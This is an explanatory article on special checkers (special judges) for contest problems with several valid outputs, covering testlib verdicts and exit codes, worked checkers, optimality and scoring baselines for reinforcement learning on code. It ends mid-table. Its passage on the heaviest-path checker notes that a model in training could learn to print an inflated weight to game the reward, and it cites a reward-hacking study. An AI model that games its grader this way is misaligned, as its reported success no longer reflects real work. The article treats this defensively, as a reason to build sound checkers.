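# Special checkers for programming problems with multiple valid outputs

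## Which programming problems need a special checker?

A checker is a program that decides whether another program's output is correct. Programming contests need one when a problem has several correct outputs, because comparing outputs with a single stored answer would fail some correct programs. Checkers are also called special judges, which OI Wiki's *Special Judge*, a Chinese reference page for contest programmers, shortens to spj. Checkers used to matter mainly to the people who set contest problems, but developers now train and test language models on the same problems, so grading errors also affect training.

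### How a judge reaches a verdict

A contest problem describes an input, the output a program must print for it, and limits on time and memory. Contestants submit source code, and an online judge grades it automatically. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017) dates such systems back to 1961 at Stanford University and divides their work into submission, assessment and scoring. The judge compiles the code during submission, runs the compiled program on each test during assessment, and combines the results into one verdict during scoring. Each test consists of an input, a reference output and the limits. The problem statement includes a few sample tests, and the rest stay hidden from contestants.

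On each test, the judge either passes the program or reports why it failed, such as Wrong Answer, Time Limit Exceeded or Runtime Error. Many judges follow the rules of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), under which a submission is correct only if it passes every test. The International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, gives partial scores instead.

*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge into two functions. The first runs the code on the input and returns what it prints. The second, which never receives the input, compares that output with the stored one and returns the status. This works for comparing two texts, but it is usually not enough when several outputs are correct. For example, whether a printed path is valid depends on the graph, which is in the input.

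The jury answer is the stored output, which normally comes from the problem setters' own solution. Exact-match grading accepts an output only if its text equals the jury answer, usually after trimming whitespace.

### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning for code, a language model writes several programs for one problem, a judge grades them, and training makes the better-graded programs more likely. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional reward as binary, with 1 for a program that passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Some developers use −1 for failure, as Nous Research did when training *NousCoder-14B*, a model for olympiad problems. Its reward was 1 for passing every test and −1 for a wrong answer, and problems had hundreds of tests on average. If the judge rejects even one output,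 the reward changes from 1 to −1.

*X-Coder* (2026) gave partial credit, with a reward of −2 for code that does not compile and otherwise five times the share of tests passed, so one wrongly rejected output lowers the reward only slightly. But when Li and colleagues compared partial credit with the binary reward on three base models, partial credit did not reliably give better final results.

The effect of a grading error on training depends on the rewards of the other programs in the group, which all attempt the same problem. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns each reward r into an advantage, (r − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Training then makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

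Suppose the model writes 16 programs and four are correct. With accurate grading, the four correct programs get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other 12 get about −0.6. If the grader rejects all four because their valid answers differ from the jury's, all 16 rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If one of the four prints the jury's answer, it gets a little under 4, while the other three get about −0.25, the same as the 12 incorrect programs.

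### One input, several correct outputs

Take a very small problem. The input lists three tasks, A, B and C, and two rules: A comes before C, and B comes before C. The program must print the tasks in an order that obeys both rules. It can print

`A B C`

or

`B A C`

and both are correct. Whichever one the setters stored, exact match rejects the other.

A programming problem can be described as a relation R(x, y), which holds if y is a correct output for input x. Suppose the jury answer a for x is correct. Exact match, which accepts only y = a, judges every possible output correctly if and only if x has one correct output. If a is the only correct output, checking y = a is equivalent to checking R(x, y). If x has more than one correct output, exact match rejects all of them except a.

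Comparing an output with a can reject a correct answer but can't accept a wrong one, because a is itself correct. *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a system for running and grading model-written code, therefore tries this faster comparison first and calls the slower checker only when the comparison fails.

There can be too many correct outputs to store. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeContests+* that n tasks can have up to n! valid orders. Ten tasks with no ordering rules have 3,628,800 valid orders, and twenty have more than two quintillion. A checker instead tests directly whether an output is valid for the input. For the task problem, it reads the rules from the input and verifies that each task appears exactly once and that A and B both come before C.

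A multi-answer problem has several correct outputs for at least one allowed input. Other inputs may have only one. In an ordering problem, for example, the rules "A before B" and "B before C" allow only `A B C`. A few sample tests can therefore make a multi-answer problem look like an ordinary one, so the wording of the statement is a better guide. *Jury advice* (2025), from the Northwestern Europe regional contest (NWERC), warns about statements of the form "If there are multiple valid solutions, you may output any one of them." A correct program may then print something other than the sample output, and contestants have to check by hand whether their output meets the conditions.

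### Which cases need their own code

Problems with more than one valid output are common. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang et al., 2025) found that 30 of 100 randomly selected problems from the contest site Codeforces needed a special judge. Some types of these problems are much easier to grade than others.

| Case | Example | Two correct responses | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid construction | Order A, B and C so that A and B precede C | `A B C` or `B A C` | Problem-specific code |
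| Optimal value with a witness | Print the weight of the heaviest path from 1 to 4, then the path | `8: 1 3 4` or `8: 1 2 4` | Problem-specific code |
| YES with a certificate, or NO | Colour two joined points with colours 1 and 2 so that they differ | `YES 1 2` or `YES 2 1` | Problem-specific code |
| Decimals within a tolerance | Print 1/3 with an error of at most 0.000001 | `0.333333` or `0.3333333333` | Numerical comparison |
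| Output in any order | Print the divisors of 6 | `1 2 3 6` or `6 3 2 1` | Sorting, then comparison |
| Interactive exchange | Find a hidden number by asking whether it is above a guess | Start with 50 or with 64 | An interactor |

Decimals and simple unordered lists need only a normalised comparison, a general rule that compares the output with the jury answer without using the input. The grader sorts both lists before comparing them, or measures the difference between the two numbers. The same kind of comparison handles differences in letter case and spacing. Under the ICPC judging notes (2024), "Yes" and "yes" count as the same answer unless the problem makes case matter, but "yse" is wrong.

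A judge's built-in comparison can handle much of this variation. The default comparison in Kattis' *Problem Package Format*, a specification for distributing contest problems, splits the submitted output and the stored answer into tokens and ignores differences in the amount of whitespace. Setters can turn on a tolerance for decimals, so that 3.14000000e-2 matches a stored 0.0314. The format has no setting for ignoring order, so a problem that accepts the divisors of 6 in any order would need a small custom checker.

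No general rule of this kind works for constructions, witnesses and certificates. The text alone doesn't show that `B A C` is as good as `A B C`, so the grader has to read the rules in the input. Quan and colleagues give an example from Codeforces. The program gets a string and must copy one of its letters over another so that the result has as few distinct rearrangements as possible. From "abc" it can make "abb", "acc", "aac" or any of three other strings, all equally good. A checker has to work out whether one copying step could have produced the output, and whether a different step would have left fewer rearrangements.

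Whether a problem needs a special checker depends much more on what the program must print than on how hard the problem is to solve. In a checker tutorial on Codeforces, Zlobober uses the task of finding the heaviest path between two points in a network without visiting any point twice. If the program must print the path and two paths tie for heaviest, both are correct. Exact match would work if the problem asked only for the weight, because there would be one correct number. It works for plain yes-or-no questions for the same reason.

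A yes-or-no problem can need a special checker if it also asks for evidence. *Certifying Algorithms* gives the example of testing whether a network is bipartite, meaning that its points can be coloured with two colours so that joined points always differ. Such a colouring proves a YES, and a closed loop with an odd number of points proves a NO. Contest setters often ask for evidence only with YES, so the checker has to rely on the jury's answer to judge a NO.

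Interactive problems have no finished output to compare until the exchange ends, so an interactor grades them instead of a checker. An interactor is a judge program that answers the submission's queries while the submission runs.

### False rejection and false acceptance

A grader can go wrong in two ways. A false rejection is a correct program or output that the grader marks wrong. A false acceptance is a wrong one that it marks correct. Here are invented counts for 100 submissions to the task-ordering problem, graded by exact match:

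| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct submissions | 20 | 30 false rejections | 50 |
| Incorrect submissions | 1 false acceptance | 49 | 50 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct submissions that the grader accepts, here 20/50, or 40%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect submissions that it rejects, here 49/50, or 98%. Judging a grader requires both rates, because one that rejected every submission would have a TNR of 100% and a TPR of 0%.

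Exact match never accepts a wrong output, but a program can have a bug that none of the tests trigger. This explains the one false acceptance in the table, and it is why Wang and colleagues read a low TNR mainly as a sign of weak tests. A faulty checker can also cause false acceptances by accepting wrong outputs.

Because a program must pass every test, even a small chance of wrongful rejection on each one adds up. Suppose a correct program's output matches the jury answer 90% of the time, independently on each test. With 25 tests, the average in the smallest version of CodeContests+, it would pass all of them only about 7% of the time. Real programs are less random. One that uses the same method as the setters' solution may match on every test, while one that breaks ties differently may fail within the first few tests.

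A wrong program, by contrast, passes only if the grader accepts every one of its outputs. This would rarely happen to a program with many wrong outputs if the checker's errors were random, but they tend not to be. For example, if the task-ordering checker never verifies that each task appears, a program that prints nothing might pass every test.

Both rates also depend on knowing which submissions are correct. Wang and colleagues used 1.72 million contest submissions that were already labeled. *CodeHacker* (2026) likewise treats the original verdicts as correct when computing the rates, but takes a TPR well below 100% as a sign that a new test has caught programs the original judge wrongly passed. A low TPR can therefore mean a bad grader or bad labels, and someone has to inspect the rejected programs to find out which.

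### Checkers, input validators and reference solutions

Contest setters write other programs that are easy to confuse with a checker, partly because their names are similar. Kattis, for example, calls a checker an "output validator" but uses "input validator" for something quite different.

An input validator tests whether an input meets the problem's constraints. It does not use a submission's output. If a test contained the rules "A before B" and "B before A", no valid order would exist, and the input validator should reject the test before any submission runs on it. Skipping this step causes false rejections that no checker can correct. When Wang and colleagues ran input validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, an older training dataset, only 67.1% passed.

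A reference solution produces the jury answer, but another correct solution can print a different output on every test. For the task problem, the reference solution might always print `A B C`. Comparing submissions with that output is just exact match again, so it would wrongly reject `B A C`.

The Kattis format requires every problem to have an input validator and at least one accepted solution, while a custom checker is optional. Setters can put any information that helps the checker in the answer file, which need not contain a correct output. For the task-ordering problem, the file could be empty because the checker needs only the rules in the input to verify an order. For the heaviest path, it would be useful to store the best weight, because a checker can add up the weights along a printed path but cannot tell from that sum whether a heavier path exists.

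## How does a checker verify one valid answer among many?

Every checker has to read files and report a verdict. Setters usually handle this with testlib, a single-file C++ library. Its author, MikeMirzayanov on Codeforces, calls it a standard solution among professional problem setters. They use it for every Codeforces round, for ICPC regional contests and for the International Olympiad in Informatics.

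### Three files and five verdicts

The judge starts a testlib checker with the names of three files: the test input, the participant's output and the jury answer. The checker reads what it needs from them, then ends with a verdict and a short message, such as "vertex 3 was used twice". Zlobober explains that the checker usually reports the verdict to the judge as an exit code, a number a program returns when it stops. The table gives the default codes from the source of Mirzayanov's *testlib*.

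| Verdict | Meaning | Who is at fault | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK | The output is valid, and optimal if the problem requires that | Nobody | 0 |
| Wrong answer | The output breaks a rule of the problem | The participant | 1 |
| Presentation error | The output does not follow the required format | The participant | 2 |
| Partially correct | The output earns some of the points | The participant, for the missing points | The score, 0 to 200 |
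| Fail | The checker has an internal error, or the jury answer is wrong or worse than the participant's | The setters | 3 |

Contest systems differ on what counts as a wrong answer and what counts as a presentation error. Yandex, which runs its own contest site, counts a wrong format, missing output and extra output as presentation errors. Codeforces was already replacing presentation error with wrong answer when Zlobober wrote the tutorial, because the two are hard to tell apart. In testlib, a number outside the allowed range was a presentation error in the tutorial, but it is a wrong answer in Mirzayanov's later source. A word where a number should be is still a presentation error, and so is an output that stops too early. The program fails the test in all of these cases.

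A participant who gets Fail, however, may be right, so the setters need to investigate. Even the largest contests have had errors in their tests. Wang and colleagues mention one in Problem J of the 2007 ICPC World Finals.

Some Fail verdicts come from testlib itself. If an error occurs while the checker reads the input or the jury answer, testlib reports Fail even if the checker's code specified wrong answer. It also reports Fail if the checker ends without giving a verdict, because a checker that ran to its last line would otherwise return 0, which means OK.

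Anyone who reuses these checkers to train a language model has to distinguish between their exit codes. If the training code treats everything except 0 as a failure, the model loses reward for the problem setters' mistakes. Partial scores can also be misread, because by default the exit code is the score itself, so a score of 0 looks like OK and a score of 1 looks like wrong answer. The codes also vary between judges. For example, testlib uses 5 for wrong answer and 6 for Fail on the ejudge system.

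### A worked example: ordering tasks

The task-ordering problem is a good first checker to write. Take four tasks and three rules: 1 comes before 3, 2 comes before 3, and 2 comes before 4. The input gives the number of tasks and the number of rules, then one rule per line:

```
4 3
1 3
2 3
2 4
```

The tasks and rules form a directed acyclic graph. Each task is a vertex, and each rule is an edge that points from the earlier task to the later one. The graph is acyclic because no path along the edges leads back to its start. An order that follows every rule is called a topological order.

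Five of the 24 possible orders are valid here: `1 2 3 4`, `1 2 4 3`, `2 1 3 4`, `2 1 4 3` and `2 4 1 3`. Suppose the jury answer is `1 2 3 4`. The checker is short:

```
read n, m and the m edges from the input
set pos[1], ..., pos[n] to 0

for i = 1 to n:
    v = next integer in the output
    if there is no such integer: PRESENTATION ERROR
    if v < 1 or v > n: WRONG ANSWER
    if pos[v] is not 0: WRONG ANSWER (v appears twice)
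    pos[v] = i

for each edge (a, b):
    if pos[a] > pos[b]: WRONG ANSWER (a must precede b)

if anything is left in the output: PRESENTATION ERROR
OK
```

The first loop checks that the output lists every task exactly once. A separate check for missing tasks is unnecessary, because n different whole numbers between 1 and n must include all of them. The loop also records each task's position, so the second loop can test a rule by comparing two positions.

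Here is what the second loop finds for two outputs that both pass the first:

| Rule | `2 4 1 3` | `1 4 2 3` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 before 3 | Positions 3 and 4, obeyed | Positions 1 and 4, obeyed |
| 2 before 3 | Positions 1 and 4, obeyed | Positions 3 and 4, obeyed |
| 2 before 4 | Positions 1 and 2, obeyed | Positions 3 and 2, broken |
| Verdict | OK | Wrong answer |

The accepted output differs from the jury answer in every position, while the rejected output starts with the same task as the jury answer. Similarity to the jury answer therefore doesn't show whether an output is correct, and this checker never reads the jury answer file.

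The checker rejects `1 2 2 4` at the second 2 and `1 2 3 5` at the 5. It also rejects `1 2 3`, which has too few numbers. The output `1 2 3 4 4` passes both loops but fails the test for leftover text. Setters who use testlib don't have to write that test, because the library checks for leftover output whenever a checker is about to return OK.

The range test also protects the checker. If a contestant's program printed −42, looking up `pos[-42]` could crash the checker, and the contestant's mistake would look like the setters' mistake. Zlobober warns that some contestant will surely print such a number.

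The checker reads the output once and the rules once, so its running time is proportional to n + m. For 200,000 tasks and 200,000 rules, that is about 400,000 short steps. A checker that searched the whole output for each rule, instead of recording positions, could need 40 billion steps. One that compared the output with a stored list of every valid order might have to check as many as n! orders.

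### Why checking is usually easier than solving

Setters can write the checker directly from the definition of a valid order, without the algorithm for finding one that participants have to devise. This makes the checker easier to design but saves no running time here, because a good solution to the ordering problem also needs only about n + m steps.

For other problems, checking an answer is vastly faster than finding one. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. There are far too many groups of 300 to try, and nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all. But given a list of 300 names, a checker only has to look up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs.

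Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that in complexity theory, P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Factoring a large number is in NP, because multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right. Researchers generally believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but this is unproven.

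A checker works whatever the answer to that question, because the participant prints a witness, an object that proves the claim, such as the 300 names. The names don't prove that no larger group exists, so a checker needs more than a witness when the problem asks for a maximum or minimum.

Sometimes even a complete output is hard to check. Suppose a problem asks for ten networks, no two of which have the same structure. Two networks that look different can become identical when their points are renumbered, and deciding whether this is possible is the graph isomorphism problem. For two networks of 20 points, there are 20! renumberings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so the checker can't try them all. It needs a faster algorithm, which may be harder to write than a solution to the original problem.

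The opposite claim, that two networks have the same structure, is much easier to check. Setters can ask participants to print the renumbering, and the checker then applies it and compares the edges.

Geometry problems can also be hard to check because a rule may be simple to state but have many special cases. In one example problem from Wang and colleagues, the input describes countries as polygons that must not overlap. A language model wrote an input validator of about 200 lines for this problem. The validator reports an overlap if a corner of one polygon lies strictly inside the other, or if an edge of one crosses an edge of the other.

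This overlap test misses two identical triangles placed exactly on top of each other. Every corner lies on the other triangle's boundary and no edges cross, so the validator accepts them. If a problem asked participants to place shapes without overlap, its checker would need the same test, and this gap would let wrong outputs through.

### YES with evidence, NO without

The claim that no answer exists is often the hardest to check. In a version of the ordering problem where the rules may contradict each other, as "1 before 2" and "2 before 1" do, the program must print YES and a valid order, or NO if there is none.

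A YES is as easy to check as before, because the order proves it. A NO comes with no evidence, so the checker can either solve the problem itself or rely on the jury answer. For task ordering, it could solve the problem, since an order exists unless the rules form a loop, and finding a loop is quick. Setters could also make participants print the loop. For the 300 friends, the checker would face the same infeasible search as the participant, and nobody knows a short proof of NO that works for every network, so the checker has to compare a NO with the jury answer.

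Zlobober recommends a pattern that fits these problems well. The setter writes one function, `readAns`, that reads an answer and verifies any evidence in it. The checker calls this function on the jury answer and then on the participant's output. An invalid order leads to Fail if it is in the jury answer and to wrong answer if it is in the participant's output. After both calls, the checker only has to compare the two words:

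| Jury answer | Participant's output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| YES, valid order | YES, valid order | OK |
| YES, valid order | YES, invalid order | Wrong answer |
| YES, valid order | NO | Wrong answer |
| NO | NO | OK |
| NO | YES, invalid order | Wrong answer |
| NO | YES, valid order | Fail |
| YES, invalid order | Anything | Fail |

The two valid orders in the first row may differ. In the second-to-last row, the participant has proved the jury wrong. A checker that compared only the words YES and NO would reject the participant's correct output.

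OI Wiki's *Checker*, a Chinese version of the tutorial with some additions, warns about a mistake that breaks this assignment of fault. testlib has two functions called `ensuref`, which stop the checker if a condition is false. The one that belongs to the file being read assigns fault correctly, but the global one always returns Fail. If a setter uses the global one inside `readAns`, a participant's invalid order produces Fail instead of wrong answer.

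The pattern can't catch every mistake by the jury. If the jury's solution misses a valid order and prints NO, a participant whose program makes the same mistake gets OK. The checker detects the error and returns Fail only when another participant prints a valid order.

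## How does a checker judge whether an answer is the best possible?

When a problem asks for the best object of some kind, such as the heaviest path, the checker must judge whether the output is optimal as well as valid. It usually gets the best value only from the jury answer, so its verdict depends on how good the setters' own solution was.

### The heaviest path

Zlobober's tutorial works through the heaviest-path problem, in which a path may not repeat a point. The sample network has four points and five edges:

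| Edge | 1–2 | 2–4 | 1–4 | 1–3 | 3–4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Three paths lead from point 1 to point 4. Path `1 4` weighs 4, `1 2 4` weighs 6 and `1 3 4` weighs 8, so the jury answer is the heaviest path, `1 3 4`.

The tutorial begins with a bad checker, which adds up the weights on the jury's path without verifying that path. The checker then verifies the participant's path and adds up its weights. If the two totals differ, the verdict is "wrong answer".

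The more serious of this checker's two faults is that it assumes the jury answer is right. If a bug made the setters' solution produce `1 2 4`, with a total of 6, the checker would reject a participant who printed the best path, `1 3 4`, with a total of 8. OI Wiki adds that correct participants also get a "wrong answer" verdict if the jury's path is invalid.

An invalid jury path can make the checker accept wrong outputs. Suppose the jury answer is `1 2 3 4`, although no edge joins 2 and 3. The checker keeps the edges in a C++ map, and looking up a missing entry with square brackets creates it with the value 0. The checker therefore gets a total of 7 for the jury's path and adds an edge of weight 0 from 2 to 3 to its copy of the network. It then rejects `1 3 4` but accepts `1 2 3 4` from any participant.

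The other fault is that the checker duplicates the code for reading a path, with one copy for the jury's path and another for the participant's. Setters who change the output format have to change both copies, which is easy for a path but error-prone for a complicated output.

The `readAns` pattern from the YES-or-NO problems fixes both faults. Here the function also returns the value of each output:

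```
readAns(file):
    read the path from file
    if the path repeats a point, uses a missing edge,
       or does not run from s to t:
           FAIL if file is the jury answer, otherwise WRONG ANSWER
    return the sum of the weights along the path

jury = readAns(jury answer)
participant = readAns(participant's output)

if participant < jury: WRONG ANSWER
if participant = jury: OK
if participant > jury: FAIL
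```

For a problem that asks for a minimum, the first and last comparisons swap. On the sample network, the checker gives these verdicts:

| Jury answer | Participant's output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `1 3 4`, weight 8 | `1 3 4`, weight 8 | OK |
| `1 3 4`, weight 8 | `1 2 4`, weight 6 | Wrong answer |
| `1 3 4`, weight 8 | `1 2 3 4`, invalid | Wrong answer |
| `1 2 4`, weight 6 | `1 3 4`, weight 8 | Fail |
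| `1 2 4`, weight 6 | `1 2 4`, weight 6 | OK |
| `1 2 3 4`, invalid | Anything | Fail |

The second-to-last row is a false acceptance, because the participant made the same mistake as the jury.

The C++ code in both tutorials has a bug. The main program reads the two endpoints into new variables named `s` and `t`, but `readAns` uses the original `s` and `t`, which are still 0. Since no path starts at point 0, the checker returns Fail on every test. Deleting the word `int` from two lines fixes it.

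### Why the checker adds up the weights itself

Some versions of the problem ask for the weight as well as the path. A program may compute the best weight correctly but reconstruct the path incorrectly, and print `8: 1 4`. A checker that used the printed 8 would accept a path that weighs only 4. The checker should add up the weights itself, compare that sum with the jury's, and reject the output if the printed number differs from the sum.

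Computing the path's weight in the checker matters even more when that weight determines a reward. If the checker used the printed number, a program could print `1000000: 1 4` and beat every jury answer. A language model in training could learn to do that long before it learned to find heavy paths.

### When a model beats the jury

Contest setters can investigate each Fail verdict, but a training run produces too many verdicts for people to read. Developers therefore have to decide in advance what happens when a model finds a better answer than the jury's. This case arises in real data. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) lists an AtCoder problem, arc190_a, whose stored reference is provably not optimal.

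The training system can reject the output, accept it, or quarantine the test, which means leaving the test out of grading until someone has investigated. Suppose a model writes 16 programs for the heaviest-path problem, and on one test the jury answer weighs 6 although a path of weight 8 exists. Four programs find the better path. Eight make the same mistake as the jury but pass every other test, and the last four fail many tests. With a binary reward, GRPO gives these advantages:

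| Policy | Four programs that find 8 | Eight that find 6 | Four that fail many tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reject | −1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Accept | +0.6 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Quarantine the test | +0.6 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Correct the jury answer and regrade | +1.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Rejecting is the worst policy here because it trains the model to repeat the jury's mistake. Any system that treats every nonzero exit code as a failure rejects by default. Accepting and quarantining both reward the four best programs and the eight flawed ones equally, and only correcting the jury's answer would separate the two groups.

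Whether a system accepts or quarantines an answer that beats the jury's matters when the checker is wrong. If the checker doesn't test for repeated points, for example, the output `1 3 1 4` has a weight of 14 and beats a correct jury answer of 8. A system that accepts this output gives full reward to an invalid path, and training makes such paths more common. OI Wiki's version of the checker has a similar gap. It changes the problem to a directed graph, in which a path may follow each edge only one way, but the code still stores every edge in both directions. A path that runs backwards along a heavy edge therefore counts as valid and may beat the jury's answer.

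Quarantine is therefore the safer default, although a program that fails only that test will now pass. The test can return once someone has used separately written code to check the path that seemed to beat the jury answer. If the path is valid, the jury answer was not optimal, and the new path can replace it.

The new path may not be optimal either. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), a study of how language models formulate optimisation problems, lists several ways to establish that an answer is optimal, including exact solutions, agreement between optimal runs, and a valid solution whose value equals a proven bound. For example, if someone proves that no path can weigh more than 8, any valid path of weight 8 is optimal.

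On small inputs, the checker can find the optimum by trying every possible answer. *Solvita* (2026), a system of language-model agents for contest problems, instructs its checker-writing agent never to read the jury answer. The checker must compute the answer by brute force or test whether the output meets the problem's conditions, including optimality. Brute force soon becomes infeasible for finding the heaviest path. If every pair of points in a network is joined by an edge, a 12-point network has 9,864,101 paths between two given points, which a computer can try quickly, but a 22-point network has more than 6 × 10¹⁸. Setters could use brute force to confirm the jury answers on small tests, but the answers to large tests would still depend on the jury's solution.

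### Scoring problems with no known optimum

For some problems, nobody knows the best possible value, so the checker verifies that the output is valid and scores its quality. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 156 such problems, 107 of them adapted from programming contests. Most scores are based on how the output compares with a simple baseline solution and a human expert's reference solution.

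One of the problems, Treasure Packing, asks a program to fill a bag with the most valuable treasure it can, within limits on mass and volume. The score is

score = 100 × clamp((v − v_base) / (v_ref − v_base), 0, 1)

where v is the value of the program's packing, v_base is the baseline's value and v_ref is the reference's value. The clamp function turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The baseline is a simple greedy algorithm, and the reference is an improved version of the program that won the original contest. GPT-5 scored 74. In UK Government BEIS's *Frontier-CS*, an implementation of the benchmark, testlib checkers return a fraction between 0 and 1 for each test, and the final score is the average.

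The choice of baseline has a large effect on training. Here are the scores of five invented outputs when the reference value is 1,000:

| Output | Baseline 0 | Baseline 600 | Baseline 900 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invalid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value 800 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Value 950 | 95 | 87.5 | 50 |
| Value 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Value 1,100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If these five outputs form a GRPO group, the program that reaches 800 has an advantage of about +0.1 with the lowest baseline, −0.5 with the middle one and −1.1 with the highest. The baseline therefore determines whether training makes this mediocre program more or less likely. With the highest baseline, the program scores no better than an invalid output, and a weak model whose programs never reach 900 would get only zeros and learn nothing from the problem.

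A generous baseline gives many points for poor solutions. In another FrontierCS problem, World Map, the program draws a square map on which the right countries share borders, and smaller maps score higher. A map scores 0 only if its side is at least six times the number of countries. For one input with five countries, the expert's map was 7 cells wide and GPT-5's was 15, but GPT-5's map still gets about two-thirds of the points.

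### Scores above the reference

The clamp also gives the same score to values of 1,000 and 1,100. This mattered less when models rarely reached the reference. In the first FrontierCS results, the best model scored 29.37 on the contest-style problems with a single attempt, while human experts scored 95.41. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of 48 tasks. In nearly all of them, an agent had to beat the code released with a research paper, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 58% of its runs. If every program in a GRPO group beats the reference, the clamp gives them all 100, and the model gets no signal about which one was best.

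The simplest remedy is to remove the upper limit. *Algorithmic Problems*, the documentation for FrontierCS's contest-style track, describes an option that returns the score without clipping. The benchmark's designers can also replace a reference once models beat it, but scores from before and after the change are then hard to compare.

Another remedy is to give less than full marks for matching the reference. FrontierCS does this in Square Packing, which asks for the smallest square container that holds n squares of side 1. Matching the reference scores 95, and the last five points are for beating it. For ten squares, the best human packing has a side of 3.707. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a valid packing in the obvious container, which has a side of 4, but this would score 0, the same as an invalid packing. Any side from 3.707 to about 3.73 scores 95, so a program that improves from 3.73 to 3.71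 gets no extra reward.

One task in FrontierCS 2 scores the speed of the agent's code relative to a human reference. The speed component is 0.5 + log₁₀(r) / 6, clipped between 0 and 1, where r is how many times faster the agent's code is than the reference. Matching the reference earns 0.5, a tenfold speedup earns about 0.67, and only a thousandfold speedup earns 1. The score therefore keeps rising well beyond the reference's speed, but small improvements change it very little.

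A single overall score can also hide a loss on an individual metric or workload. To pass a task in FrontierCS 2, an agent must beat the reference on every metric and every held-out workload, and most runs with a higher overall score than the reference failed to do so. The pass rule, however, ignores how large an improvement is. On a task about private database lookups, one agent shrank the messages far more than any other passing run, but every pass counted the same.

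Some training systems need no expert reference. He, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierSmith*, turn ordinary contest problems into problems with no known optimum and suggest this score for maximisation:

score = max(0, (v − v_base) / max(v, v_base))

With a baseline of 600, a value of 800 scores 0.25, 1,200 scores 0.5 and 2,400 scores 0.75. The score rises with the value but never reaches 1. The baseline can come from a weak solution, even a random valid one.

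*NP-Engine* (2025) instead treats a heuristic program's solution as optimal and divides the model's value by the heuristic's. The paper gives the reward's range as above 0 and up to 1, but if the heuristic finds a value of 6 and the model finds 8, the reward is 1.33. As when a contestant beats the jury's answer, the reference solution wasn't optimal, though here the better solution earns a higher reward.

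### Ranking programs against each other

A judge can also compare submissions with each other instead of with a baseline. *Exploring Automated Code Evaluation Systems and Resources for Code Analysis* (Rahman, 2023) describes contests that score optimisation problems relative to the best submission on each test.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, applied the idea to training. They identify two problems with using raw scores as rewards. One is that tests can have different score scales. If scores differ by thousands on one test and by tens on another, the first test dominates the average, even if the second better separates good programs from bad.

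The other problem is that a common method can outweigh a better one. Suppose one program in a group uses an excellent method and has an advantage of 1.5, while ten use variants of a mediocre method and have advantages of 0.2 each. The ten advantages add up to 2.0, so the update may favour the mediocre method.

RiVER ranks the programs separately on each test. In a group of 16, the best program gets 1 and an invalid one gets −1. The other valid programs get between 0.5 and −0.5, depending on rank. RiVER uses each program's average score over all tests directly as that program's advantage. If two programs tie for first place, both get 0.5. If all 16 tie, each gets 0.

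Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 12 tasks from AtCoder's heuristic contests, where no optimum is known. Its rating on other heuristic contests rose from 845 to 903 with raw scores and to 987 with RiVER. On ordinary pass-or-fail problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, its accuracy fell from 40.4% to 40.2% with raw scores but rose to 43.3% with RiVER. RiVER's advantage over raw scores was less consistent for a second model, GLM-Z1-9B. On one version of LiveCodeBench, another pass-or-fail benchmark, that model's accuracy rose from 49.2% to 53.3% with raw scores and to 54.7% with RiVER.

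Ranking gives the best of 16 poor programs the same reward as the best of 16 excellent ones, so developers need a fixed reference to measure whether the model is improving. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) still uses raw scores. It rewards a program with its contest score on locally generated tests, or with zero if the program is incorrect or exceeds the time or memory limit.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from finer grading of quality. He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 of their open-ended problems, which raised its average FrontierCS score from 1.80 to 10.62. Training on 200 ordinary contest problems with a pass-or-fail reward raised it only to 5.38. But the two runs used different problems as well as different rewards, and FrontierCS resembles the open-ended set. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compared reward designs more directly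 by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write efficient code. A reward for reaching the top 30% worked better than a smoothly graded one when the final test counted only the top 10% as a success.

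## How should decimals, unordered lists and formatting be compared?

A normalised comparison is enough when correct outputs differ only in a number's last digits, the order of a list or the layout. But it will reject some correct outputs if it is too strict and accept some wrong ones if it ignores too much.

### Tolerances for decimals

Let j be the jury's number, p the participant's number and ε the tolerance. The absolute error is |p − j|, and the relative error is |p − j| / |j|. Many contests accept a number if either error is at most ε, which is the same as

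|p − j| ≤ ε × max(1, |j|)

NWERC explains the rule by saying that the larger of the two bounds applies. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a correct answer of 0.005 allows anything from 0.004999 to 0.005001, and a correct answer of 5,000 allows anything from 4,999.995 to 5,000.005. Here are the two tests on four other outputs, again with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶:

| Jury | Output | Absolute error | Relative error | Accept if either passes |
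|---:|---:|---|---|---|
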